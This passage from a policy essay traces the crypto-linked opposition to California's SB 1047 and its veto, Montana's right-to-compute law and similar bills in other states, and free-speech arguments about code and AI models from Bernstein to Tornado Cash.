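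Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered on 2 August with a 14-page letter signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. Ramaswamy had led the Justice Department's money-laundering section and later managed risk and compliance at cLabs, the company that developed the Celo blockchain. The letter does not mention crypto, but some of its arguments resemble those in Coinbase's dispute with the SEC. Ramaswamy argued that vague terms would deny developers fair notice of what was illegal and that the new regulator would have "unchecked discretion". He compared a shutdown mechanism to a backdoor in encryption, which criminals can use as easily as the police. He also cited research on companies' SEC disclosures to argue that certifications would list every conceivable risk.

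These similarities are weak evidence of a connection by themselves, because lawyers object to vague wording in all kinds of laws and programmers were using the backdoor argument in the 1990s, long before bitcoin. Ramaswamy's career is better evidence, since he moved from a crypto company to a firm that was fighting regulators over both technologies.

In a third letter, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, ten free-market policy specialists, including Thierer, accused Wiener of writing the precautionary principle into law. That principle is the opposite of Thierer's permissionless innovation. A copy from the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) lists the other signatories, including Lisa Nelson of ALEC Action. ALEC Action's parent organisation writes model bills for state legislators and later promoted one of the right-to-compute bills that the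 fight over SB 1047 inspired.

California's lobbying disclosures show little about how much the campaign against SB 1047 cost, because companies report quarterly totals, not spending on each bill. Google reported more than $10.7 million for July to September 2024, the largest quarterly total in a decade, according to CalMatters (2024). Nearly all of it went to two groups for advertising and coalition-building, and LAist links those advertisements to bills to make technology companies pay for news, not to SB 1047. Meta reported $366,000 for all its state lobbying that quarter.

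The available figures for a16z cover only federal lobbying, so they do not show how much it spent against SB 1047. The firm spent $450,000 on lobbying in Washington that quarter, slightly more than OpenAI, according to Axios (2024). The Revolving Door Project reports that it spent $660,000 in the first quarter of 2026 on AI, digital assets and other issues, so it was lobbying for both industries at once.

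### Which opponents had ties to crypto

Besides a16z, Y Combinator was the opponent with the clearest connection to crypto. It had funded Coinbase in 2012, and Garry Tan, its chief executive in 2024, had been one of the exchange's earliest investors. Thierer and some of his fellow signatories had defended crypto in policy debates.

Most of the bill's powerful opponents did not share a16z's stake in cryptocurrency. Google warned that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. Meta feared it would threaten the open release of models like its own Llama. OpenAI preferred federal rules, and Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision of his bill, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki. Meta had abandoned its digital currency project in 2022, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had co-founded the crypto venture Worldcoin with money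 from a16z, among others, but neither company had taken a leading part in the crypto industry's fight with the SEC.

The academic critics included Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's AI laboratory, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor often called the "godmother of AI". They complained that the bill regulated models instead of harmful uses, as Goldman (2024) reports in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*. Some of these critics were linked to a16z through its AI investments. The firm had invested in Li's startup, which she did not disclose in an article against the bill, according to Lovely. It was also an early investor in Databricks, an AI company co-founded by Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who opposed the bill.

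Several Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, including Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, who all represented parts of the San Francisco Bay Area. Lofgren (2024) wrote to Wiener as the senior Democrat on the House science committee and said she rarely contacted the state legislature. Her main complaint, which did not come from crypto or Little Tech, was that the bill dealt with hypothetical dangers and neglected present ones such as misinformation and discrimination.

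### Jail, proof of harmlessness and startups

Y Combinator warned in its letter that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Midha also spoke of founders risking "jail time". The bill at that point did require certification under penalty of perjury. Wiener answered that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake about a model's dangers would not be a crime.

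Wiener was right that Y Combinator's claim was false, but critics also made a more careful version of it. Chris Lengerich, a startup founder interviewed by Bloomberg Law, pointed out that people usually swear to things that have already happened. An AI developer would have had to swear to a judgment about future risks, with no court decisions to show how a jury might later see it. In Andreessen Horowitz's letter, Ramaswamy added that executives would have to choose which risks to mention and how to describe them, and might fear prosecution for leaving one out. Legislators dealt with this by dropping the perjury penalty. The final bill still required a senior officer to sign a yearly statement of compliance, but not under oath.

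Midha also claimed that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for any hazardous purpose, and the coalition letter also referred to a guarantee. At the time, the bill required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than "full certainty or practical certainty". Six weeks after Midha's interview, Ramaswamy quoted that definition in his own letter and argued instead that nobody could tell how much less than certainty would be enough.

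That is a real difficulty, but American courts have long used the replacement standard, "reasonable care," in ordinary negligence cases. The California Legislature also listed what a court should consider, including the quality of a developer's safety plan, how faithfully the developer followed it and how the plan compared with those of similar companies.

SB 1047 covered a model only if its training passed two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost. As computing prices fell, a training run of 10^26 operations would eventually cost less than $100 million, and the bill would no longer cover it. Midha and Ramaswamy both had this effect backwards when they said that cheaper computing would soon bring startups under the bill. Thierer and his co-signatories understood it and complained that a competitor could train an equally powerful model later and escape regulation.

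Ramaswamy also compared the computing threshold to old export controls on supercomputers, which would now apply to smartphones. But those controls measured operations per second, whereas SB 1047 counted the total operations in a training run. By the figure in his letter, an iPhone 14 would need about 200,000 years to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. His better argument was that some AI startups were raising well over $100 million. A few of them might have become subject to the bill, though by then they would probably not have been small companies.

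Wiener overstated his case too. He told the two firms that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. The final bill let the attorney general seek fines over an imminent threat, and a court order before any harm had occurred. He also said the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, but its definition of a developer did not mention doing business there. Ramaswamy had noticed the omission and thought companies could escape the law by leaving the state.

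### The open-source objection

Midha predicted that the bill would leave US open-source AI research "completely crushed". Much of the argument concerned the shutdown duty, because a developer that has published a model's weights cannot switch off other people's copies. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, assured Lofgren that the duty applied only to models in the developer's possession. Ramaswamy had read the July draft as exempting only altered copies. The final text ended the dispute by limiting the duty to models and copies that the developer controlled.

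A better objection concerned the test a model had to pass before release. Under the final text, a developer could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a "derivative" of it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Derivatives included exact copies and many modified ones. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor for misuse, block users and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of these things, and other people can remove the safeguards for a small fraction of the original training cost. The developer of an open model would therefore have had to consider what the model could do without safeguards, while a competitor could sell an equally capable model behind filters. As models grew more capable, the rule would have blocked more and more open releases of models that companies could still have offered as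 closed services.

The coalition letter's signatories conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but called it "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". Startups that cannot afford to train a large model build on open ones, and academics need access to the weights to study how models work. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, told Goldman that public bodies, charities and groups of researchers also train large models. He supported the aim of making developers more accountable, but thought the bill's drafters misunderstood how such groups work.

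One can reply that the bill was supposed to have this effect, because a safety law should prevent the publication of a model that can help someone make a biological weapon and whose safeguards a user can easily remove. The bill excluded harms based on information people could reasonably find elsewhere, and according to Wiener, no publicly released model had yet reached 10^26 operations. The text also had a gap that favoured open developers. Read literally, its definition covered lightly fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, although a court might still have ruled that the original model had enabled the harm.

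Stoica predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill failed and Chinese developers took the lead anyway, so the outcome depended on much more than SB 1047. The objection that the bill would harm open-source AI does not depend on his forecast. The bill would not have affected most open-source AI, but it would probably have stopped some open releases of the most capable models. Whether that restriction was justified depends on how dangerous those models are.

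None of the three opposition letters mentioned Tornado Cash, the crypto industry's own fight over whether developers are responsible for software they release. Meta, IBM and university researchers raised the open-source objection to SB 1047 just as readily, and they were defending the way they already worked.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended version the next day by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Senate opposition had grown from one vote in May to nine, but the campaign did not come close to defeating the bill in the legislature.

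Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024) argued that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that it did not consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wrote that any law should rest on evidence about what AI systems can do.

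Newsom's point about small models was partly fair. The state agency could have lowered the computing threshold, but the $100 million floor would still have exempted any cheaper model, however dangerous. This reasoning suggests a law that covers more companies, which makes it an odd one for a16z to welcome. Newsom also openly disagreed with those who said there was no problem to solve or that California had no role in solving it. He did not mention jail, proof of harmlessness or open source. His emphasis on evidence and existing risks was closer to Lofgren's letter than to Midha's interview.

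Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*, called the firm's effort "a winning crusade". Some evidence supports this. Lovely traces how claims a16z had promoted reappeared in Li's article, how Pelosi then cited Li and her colleagues in Congress, and how OpenAI cited Pelosi. When Newsom announced the veto, he said he would work with Li on new safeguards, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Law firm Covington & Burling's *California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill* (2024) called the public appeals from California's members of Congress rare.

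Newsom had doubts before most of this happened. At a conference in May, he warned legislators not to "over regulate" or "chase a shiny object". He opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Google, Meta and OpenAI all wanted the bill stopped. These pressures might well have led to a veto without a16z's campaign. a16z probably made the veto easier to defend by turning a technical state bill into a national controversy, but no public evidence shows that it changed Newsom's mind. It more clearly helped bring about the summer's amendments, although Anthropic and open-source developers had also pressed for changes. Casado, one of the a16z partners who had argued hardest against the bill, said in December that he was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate on regulation.

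### SB 53

Newsom asked Li and other experts to advise him on AI rules, and their 2025 report recommended that developers disclose more about how they handle risk. According to Wiener's office, he based his next bill, SB 53, on that advice and on voluntary promises the large developers had already made. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

SB 53 kept SB 1047's computing threshold, its planning, reporting and whistleblower rules, and a proposal for a public computing cluster. It dropped the shutdown duty, the yearly outside audits, the customer checks for computing providers, the new state board, and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A developer that meets its disclosure duties may publish a model's weights, so the main open-source objection to SB 1047 does not apply to SB 53. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, whereas under SB 1047 a developer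 could have been fined about $10 million for a first violation involving even the cheapest covered model. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for selecting models by their size, yet he signed a law that does the same, so SB 1047's duties had probably troubled him more than its threshold.

a16z resisted SB 53 much less than SB 1047. The American Innovators Network, a group the firm backed, spent over $50,000 on more than 90 digital advertisements in California over three months in 2025, according to *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech’s Super PAC Surge*, a report by the campaign group Tech Oversight. Some asked legislators to "stand with Little Tech", but most of those that Tech Policy Press describes attacked other bills, including one on children's use of chatbots. After the signing, Collin McCune, a16z's head of government affairs, acknowledged that SB 53 took some account of startups' needs but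 objected that it regulated how companies develop AI. Midha had made a similar argument a year earlier, insisting that the law should punish people who misuse models rather than regulate the models themselves.

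## From a right to mine bitcoin to a right to compute

In January 2025 Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator in Montana, proposed a right to compute. People would have a legal right to own and use computing resources, and government could restrict that right only for compelling reasons. The opponents of SB 1047 had fought a single bill, while Zolnikov's proposal was a general defence against laws like it. Two years earlier he had won Montanans a right to mine bitcoin. This is the most direct link from a crypto law to an AI law, though the connection is through the sponsor and his allies, as the two texts share almost no wording.

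### The right to mine

Bitcoin miners, who earn coins by lending the network computing power, use a lot of electricity, which brought them into conflict with local governments. In 2020, Missoula County, Montana, passed a zoning ordinance that required miners to buy or build enough renewable energy to match their consumption, according to CoinDesk's *Montana Senate Passes Bill Protecting Crypto Miners* (2023). Zolnikov complained in Blockworks' *Montana Crypto Mining Bill Passes House, Headed to Governor’s Desk* that miners "have been facing discrimination at the local level" in Montana and other states.

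The Montana Legislature's *An Act Generally Revising Cryptocurrency Laws* (2023), better known as SB 178, stops cities, towns and counties from imposing requirements on mining businesses unless data centers in the area face them too. Local governments cannot keep miners out of industrial zones, or stop people from mining at home except through existing noise ordinances. The state's utility commission cannot charge miners much more for electricity than similar industrial users, after accounting for the cost of serving them. No government in the state may add a tax to a payment merely because it was made in cryptocurrency.

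Most of these provisions require equal treatment. A county may still regulate how much power miners use, as long as it regulates data centers the same way.

### The broader right

Zolnikov's SB 212, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), drops the comparison with other businesses. It requires any restriction on privately owning computing resources, or using them for lawful purposes, to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Its definition of computing resources includes hardware, software, algorithms, networks, cryptography and machine learning. The definition does not mention cryptocurrency, but a mining computer plainly fits it. SB 212 also applies to the state itself, including all its branches and departments, whereas SB 178 mainly bound local governments and the utility commission.

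Missoula County could have satisfied the 2023 law by extending its renewable energy rule to every data center. Under the 2025 law, the county might still lose, because it would have to prove that the rule was necessary and that no less restrictive rule would work.

Both laws treat computing as a matter of property. SB 178 classed digital assets as personal property, and SB 212 derives its right to compute from the Montana constitution's protections of property and free expression. An Arizona law from the same month, HB 2342, falls between the two. It stops local governments from restricting how people use computing power at home, and MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) describes it as aimed more at crypto miners, though it also covers AI.

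Montana's Senate passed SB 212 by 50 votes to 0 and its House by 61 to 38, according to LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025). Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on 16 April 2025.

### The people behind the bill

The right-to-compute movement grew out of campaigns for access to cryptography and, more recently, for the rights of the crypto industry, according to Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*. The Montana bill came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in the state that also promotes crypto. Tanner Avery, who runs its technology work, said the bill was partly a response to the more than 600 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2024. *Montana Leads the Way on Digital Liberty* (Boeh, 2025), an article for an allied think tank in South Carolina, confirms that the institute helped draft the bill. Legislative staff assigned a drafter on 23 September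 2024, when Governor Newsom had not yet signed or vetoed SB 1047.

A parallel campaign began outside Montana. Steve Cobb had moved to New Hampshire with the Free State Project, a libertarian migration movement, and later went to Germany, where he worked for an AI startup based in Dubai. He launched a right-to-compute website in about January 2024 and also wrote a model policy. That same month, the company Haltia.AI announced a "#RightToCompute" campaign, inspired partly by Andreessen's techno-optimist manifesto, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Haltia.AI Advocates for #RightToCompute* (2024). Cobb told Pluribus News that SB 1047 particularly worried him, but Wiener introduced that bill only in February 2024, so it more likely became a target of the campaign than prompted it.

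Cobb gave the idea to Keith Ammon, a Republican in New Hampshire's House of Representatives whom he knew from his time there. Ammon said he drafted a constitutional amendment largely because of Biden's executive order on AI, which he considered an overreach that favoured big companies over startups. "We don't want three giant companies controlling the whole space," he said. The founders of a16z had made a similar argument. In the same session, Ammon sponsored a bill to let the state treasurer put up to 10% of public funds into bitcoin.

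Adam Thierer greeted the Montana bill on X with "BOOM … THIS IS THE WAY!" He said in the R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* that he had no part in writing it but had argued for a right to compute "in a broad sense" for 34 years. He would therefore have started well before bitcoin existed.

The conservative American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) adopted a model bill, the *Right to Compute Act*, on 11 August 2025. Its drafters copied Montana's text so closely that the nine-section model still refers in places to "sections 1 through 7", the numbering in the Montana law. ALEC later promoted the model as a limit on new rules for both AI tools and digital assets, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit*.

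The people behind the right to compute and their allies therefore have well-documented ties to crypto. The argument itself has a weaker connection, since Thierer had been making it all along, and the published accounts of the Montana bill mention no crypto money. Much of the support came from free-market policy groups that would probably defend any new technology. Taylor Barkley and Bryce Chinault of the Abundance Institute, two of the bills' most active advocates, had both worked at the Mercatus Center, which published the 2013 bitcoin primer.

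### How the burden of proof moves

A company that challenges an ordinary business regulation usually has to show that the regulator exceeded its powers or had no reasonable basis for the rule. Courts seldom require the government to prove that its rule is the best one available. Right-to-compute laws replace this standard with strict scrutiny, the test American courts apply to restrictions on fundamental rights such as free speech. Under strict scrutiny, the government has to justify the restriction, which it often fails to do.

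Suppose a Montana agency ordered developers to test every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, before release, for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A developer that objected would first have to show that the Act applied, which would not be difficult. The Act covers machine learning and counts any "condition, test, permit, or administrative practice" as a government action if it restricts the normal use of computing resources. The order would restrict that use by delaying each release until the developer had run the tests.

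The developer might also have to show that the order infringed its rights to property or free expression, because Montana's wording is ambiguous. It could mean that every restriction on computing infringes those rights, or that only restrictions that infringe them must pass the stricter test. Ammon's later bill in New Hampshire removed the ambiguity by protecting lawful computing itself.

The agency would then have to defend its order. Preventing mass deaths is surely a compelling interest. The Act lists four such interests: risk planning for infrastructure that AI controls, action against fraud, protection from harmful deepfakes, and action against nuisances from data centers. The list does not mention biological weapons, but it is not exhaustive.

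Necessity would be harder to prove. The agency would need evidence that models of this size can give an attacker real help and that developers' own testing is not good enough. It would also have to show that no less restrictive measure would work. The developer could suggest prosecuting people who misuse the model, or requiring companies to publish whatever tests they already run. The agency could reply that prosecution after an epidemic comes too late, and that a company that has run no tests has nothing to publish. A court might uphold a narrow order backed by good evidence, but it would probably strike down one that covered all large models because one of them might someday prove dangerous.

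Supporters want this result. Thierer told Pluribus News that the right "reverses the burden of proof" and makes innovators "innocent until proven guilty". In the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025), Barkley argues that a rule against harmful conduct will last longer than technical requirements based on today's assumptions. He has a point about computing thresholds, which can become outdated within a few years. His colleague Chinault wrote in *Testimony in Support of HB 1124* that the state should justify restrictions with "demonstrable harm, not speculative risk".

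That is a sensible default for most software, because mistakes are usually small and the developer can correct them. It is less convincing for the disasters that AI safety laws address. Criminal courts presume innocence when judging past acts, but safety tests are meant to find dangers before anyone is hurt, which is why governments make drug companies and aircraft manufacturers prove safety in advance. Tests are also one of the main ways to find out whether a model is dangerous. If Montana's law requires evidence of danger before the state can order a test, the state has to rely on tests that developers run voluntarily or that other governments require.

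A disclosure law like California's SB 53 would be less vulnerable to this kind of challenge than SB 1047 would have been, because a duty to publish a safety plan does not obviously restrict anyone's ownership or use of a computer. The duty could still raise a separate First Amendment question.

### Whom the law can bind

Montana's definition of a government entity includes every branch of the state, so on paper the Act binds the legislature too. But ordinary statutes have equal rank, and when courts cannot reconcile two of them, they generally follow the later one. Only a constitutional provision could stop Montana's legislators from repealing the Right to Compute Act, or from passing their own SB 1047 with a clause exempting it from the Act.

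Agencies and towns are in a weaker position because they must follow state laws and cannot repeal them. The Montana Legislature's *Right to compute* (2025), the Act's main provision, appears in the state code under the heading "State agency actions affecting private property". ALEC suggests a similar place for its model.

A court could give the Act more force than this. The legislature claims in the Act's findings that Montana's constitution already contains a right to compute, within the rights to property and free expression. If the state's supreme court agreed, the right would also bind later legislatures, but the court need not accept the legislature's reading.

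The Act thus gives little protection against the measures that alarmed its supporters. Cobb was worried about a California bill and Ammon about a presidential order, but a Montana statute has no force in California and the Act does not affect federal law. State AI safety laws also tend to come from legislatures, which can exempt them from a statute like this one. Barkley and Chinault's *Right to Compute Explained* passes over this weakness when it suggests that a right to compute would give people in Colorado a defence against that state's AI Act. A new statute might do so for a time, but Colorado's legislators could remove the defence at any time.

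Barkley and Chinault also warn that a family could need special approval to run a powerful home server, and they cite SB 1047 as a step in that direction. No home server comes near that bill's thresholds, which they partly acknowledge by calling the bill a precedent for lower ones. The precedent is a reasonable worry, though the bill's cost floor would have been an obstacle to extending it to home servers.

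### Montana's own safety rule

The version of SB 212 that Zolnikov first introduced in the Montana Legislature had a stricter safety requirement than the final version. Anyone who used AI to control critical infrastructure had to be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time, and had to review and test a fallback plan every year. A shutdown requirement had also been among the most disputed parts of SB 1047, but that one applied to model developers, while Zolnikov's applied to the operators of facilities such as power plants.

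The final law requires these operators only to write a "reasonable" risk management policy that considers a recognised standard, and they may write it after deploying the system. According to MultiState, the duty covers 22 categories of facility, including water systems and telecommunications networks. It applies only if the AI makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the Act does not define. Chatbots are exempt if their terms of use forbid unlawful content. The Act sets no penalty and assigns no agency to check compliance. Even so, Western Montana News' *Montana Leads the Nation with Groundbreaking Right to Compute Act* reported that the law required a shutdown mechanism and annual reviews.

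Other changes gave governments more room to regulate. The first version accepted only compelling interests "in public health or safety", while the final one accepts any interest of the highest order in protecting the public. Legislators also removed fees from the list of government actions that the law restricts, which could make it easier for a town to charge a data center for the costs it imposes.

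ALEC's model omits the duty on infrastructure operators. It mentions risk policies for such facilities only as an example of what a state may have a compelling reason to require.

### New Hampshire and the other copies

Ammon first tried to put a right to compute in New Hampshire's constitution, where it could have bound the legislature. His amendment, CACR 6, had no stated exceptions. If legislators had approved it, voters would have decided in November 2026, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* (2025). The House rejected it by voice vote on 7 January 2026 (LegiScan, *NH CACR6*, 2026).

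The House received Ammon's second attempt, an ordinary bill called HB 1124, on the same day. Its text, given in the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Detail* (2026), takes its definitions and four compelling interests almost word for word from the Montana law and ALEC's model. It also cites the state constitution's right to privacy as a basis. Ammon had an AI tool give spoken testimony at a hearing. He wrote in an email that the government would need a compelling reason to stop any combination of logic gates, the basic switches in a computer, just as it may not restrict how people combine the letters of the alphabet. Logic gates, like letters, can be combined into something harmless or dangerous, so the comparison doesn't settle how a court should judge a particular model.

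The bill passed the House on 11 March without a recorded count, after a committee had backed it 15 to 0. In the same week, the House rejected a one-year moratorium on new data centers, according to Business NH Magazine. It also voted 185 to 156 against a special electricity rate for very large users. Kat McGhee, the Democrat who proposed the rate, wanted to stop data centers from raising other people's bills. Michael Vose, a Republican, called her proposal "a data center killer bill in disguise". Montana had the same dispute over bitcoin miners in 2023.

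By then at least ten other states were considering moratoriums on data centers, and some supporters saw HB 1124 as a defence against them. In *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the "Right to Compute"* (2026), the libertarian Reason Foundation told legislators that the bill would help "affected innovators" challenge moratoriums and discriminatory energy rules. It also asked them to narrow the exception for nuisances, so that a town could not approve a data center and then call it a nuisance after the next election. *HB1124* (2026), a page on the advocacy group Cornerstone's bill tracker, counts 96 submissions against the bill, 11 in favour and 1 neutral, though people who write to a legislature are not a representative sample.

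HB 1124 failed in the Senate. The judiciary committee voted 5 to 0 to refer it to interim study, and the full Senate agreed by voice vote on 14 May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *Relative to the right to compute* (2026). Referral to interim study in the second year of a legislative term normally ends a bill unless someone reintroduces it. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) lists it among bills that did not become law. The official record includes no reason for the decision, so it is unclear whether the opposition to data centers determined the outcome.

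Legislators in Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia introduced similar bills. Steve Demetriou, a sponsor of Ohio's HB 392, also sponsored the Ohio Blockchain Basics Act, which would protect miners from hostile zoning. The Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) did not list any of the three bills as actively moving in late April 2026. Montana was then still the only state with a general right to compute.

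### Whom it protects

Critics object that these laws protect companies more than individuals. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* noted that their timing was convenient for corporations racing to build data centers. The Local Solutions Support Center, which defends the powers of local governments, objected that most of the bills would set a very high legal standard for any local restriction on AI. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favors AI safety rules, called the idea "deeply out of touch" with a public that wants some regulation.

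The wording gives the critics some support. It does not distinguish a student's laptop from a data center that uses as much power as a city. The companies that own the most computing equipment have the most to gain from a right to use it, and they can afford to sue. NetChoice, the trade association for large internet companies, testified for New Hampshire's bill and welcomed its strict scrutiny standard (*New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act*, 2026). Montana's legislature passed SB 212 in the same session that it considered bills to ease taxes and oversight for data centers, according to Route Fifty's *Legislators propose bills to back data centers, legislate blockchain technology* (2025).

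Chinault replied in his testimony that restrictions on computing hurt startups, students and researchers first, because they have the least money for permits and lawyers. ALEC Action, ALEC's lobbying arm, denied in *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026) that the bill was a "carveout" for AI companies and pointed to its exceptions for fraud, deepfakes and nuisances. Those exceptions answer the charge that companies could do as they pleased, but they would not obviously help residents who complain about higher electricity bills, since nuisance law usually deals with things like noise and fumes.

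Chinault's argument about small users is strongest against rules that would apply to everyone, such as a licence for any advanced software. It is weak against laws like SB 53, which exempt small developers from their heaviest duties, and it hardly applies to disputes over where to put a data center. Individuals would gain most from a right to compute if a government tried to stop people from running open models on their own machines. Even then they would need a practical way to complain, and Chinault suggested adding a section to HB 1124 that explained how to dispute a violation. Montana's law has no such section. The state's earlier 2023 law is much more specific about individuals' rights, allowing people to mine bitcoin at home if they comply with the noise ordinance.

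## Code as speech: the censorship argument in court

Montana's legislators cannot repeal the First Amendment as they can the right to compute they created. If computer code or an AI model's answers count as speech, a court can strike down a law that restricts them, however many legislators voted for it. Cryptographers made this argument in the 1990s, and crypto developers revived it in 2022. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued three states using a rather different version of it.

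### Bernstein's encryption program

In the early 1990s the State Department treated strong encryption software as a weapon under export law. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with an explanatory paper. Officials told him he needed an arms exporter's licence, since foreigners could read whatever he posted online. He sued in 1995 with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group whose founders included the cypherpunk John Gilmore.

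Bernstein won before a trial judge, and in May 1999 two of three appeal judges sided with him in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers read one another's source code, the text a programmer writes, and use it to express scientific ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. The export rules therefore required scholars to get permission before speaking, without giving officials clear standards or letting applicants appeal to a court. Fletcher did not say that all software is expressive, and she left open the status of object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought even source code was mainly a tool for making a computer do something.

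Fletcher's opinion is famous, but it is not binding precedent because the court withdrew it four months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its export rules, the rehearing never took place, and a judge dismissed what was left of the suit in 2003.

Other courts accepted part of her reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another case about encryption exports, a federal appeals court in Ohio held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may have good reason to regulate what the code does. A federal appeals court in New York went further in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), which concerned a program for unlocking DVD copy protection. The judges agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted what the program does when run. They applied intermediate scrutiny,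 under which a rule must serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and must not burden much more speech than necessary. The claim that "code is speech" is therefore roughly correct in American law, but a court may still uphold restrictions on the code.

### Tornado Cash

When the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, GitHub took down the program's source code. EFF represented Matthew Green, a Johns Hopkins cryptographer who reposted the code for teaching and research. Within weeks, the Treasury announced that Americans could still copy, publish and discuss the code, as long as they did not use it to move money. That removed the best speech argument against the sanctions, because the Treasury was no longer restricting the publication of code, which Bernstein had fought to do.

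Coinbase funded a lawsuit in Texas by six users of the program, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. They argued partly that the sanctions burdened speech, for example by removing a way to donate anonymously to political causes. The trial judge, Robert Pitman, rejected this argument in 2023 because the First Amendment does not guarantee anyone a particular payment service. Coin Center sued in Florida, arguing among other things that the sanctions would expose its donors, and also lost before the trial judge.

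The users won on appeal in November 2024 on property grounds rather than speech grounds. The sanctions statute lets the government block foreigners' property, and the judges held that code is not property if nobody owns it or can keep others from using it. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and Coin Center's appeal ended that summer because there was nothing left to decide.

Roman Storm, one of the program's developers, raised the speech argument as a defence to criminal charges. Judge Katherine Polk Failla, who had let the SEC's suit against Coinbase go ahead, refused to dismiss the charges in September 2024. She held that prosecutors had charged Storm over what he and his partners did with the program, and that the First Amendment does not protect a program's ability to perform a task. Storm was convicted on the licensing charge in August 2025 and asked Failla to set the verdict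 aside. A Dutch court had already sentenced another developer, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months for money laundering, and he appealed.

Two weeks after Storm's conviction, Matthew Galeotti, who was running the Justice Department's criminal division, told a crypto audience that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. He said prosecutors would not bring new cases for the offence Storm was convicted of against developers whose software is truly decentralised and leaves users in control of their own coins. After a change of government, crypto developers got much of the protection they had failed to win in court with free speech arguments. Exchanges had gained similar relief from the SEC.

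### Are model weights speech?

People make three free-speech claims about AI: that a model's weights are speech, that its outputs are speech, and that a law requiring safety disclosures forces developers to speak. The claim about weights is closest to Bernstein's. Researchers publish weights so that others can study, test and build on a model, and a government that made them ask permission first would be acting much like the State Department in 1993.

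The main difficulty is that Fletcher's reasoning relied on the fact that people read source code. Nobody writes a model's weights by hand or can read an idea in a list of several hundred billion numbers. In that respect, weights are more like the object code that Fletcher set aside. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, made a similar argument in a 2024 *Lawfare* article, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. A defender of open models can answer that some scientists study weights directly, and that publishing them is the only practical way to let others check the work. This might win some protection for research releases, but a court that followed *Corley* would still consider what the model can do. A well-supported rule against publishing a model that helps people make biological weapons would have a good chance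 of surviving.

xAI has not asked a judge to decide this question in any of its suits. California's SB 1047 might have raised it, because the bill forbade developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk. Even then, *Bernstein* would have been an awkward precedent, because the worst feature of the encryption rules was officials' unlimited discretion over who could publish, and SB 1047 did not make developers apply for permission. The export controls that the Commerce Department placed on Anthropic's models in June 2026 were more like the encryption rules, because officials imposed them under the same branch of law and without published standards. But they restricted access to models running on Anthropic's own servers, not publication, and the department withdrew them after 18 days.

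### Are a model's outputs speech?

xAI made this claim most fully against Colorado. The state's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, was not an AI safety law in the sense of one aimed at catastrophes. It covered AI used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and the like, and required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination and to disclose how they did so.

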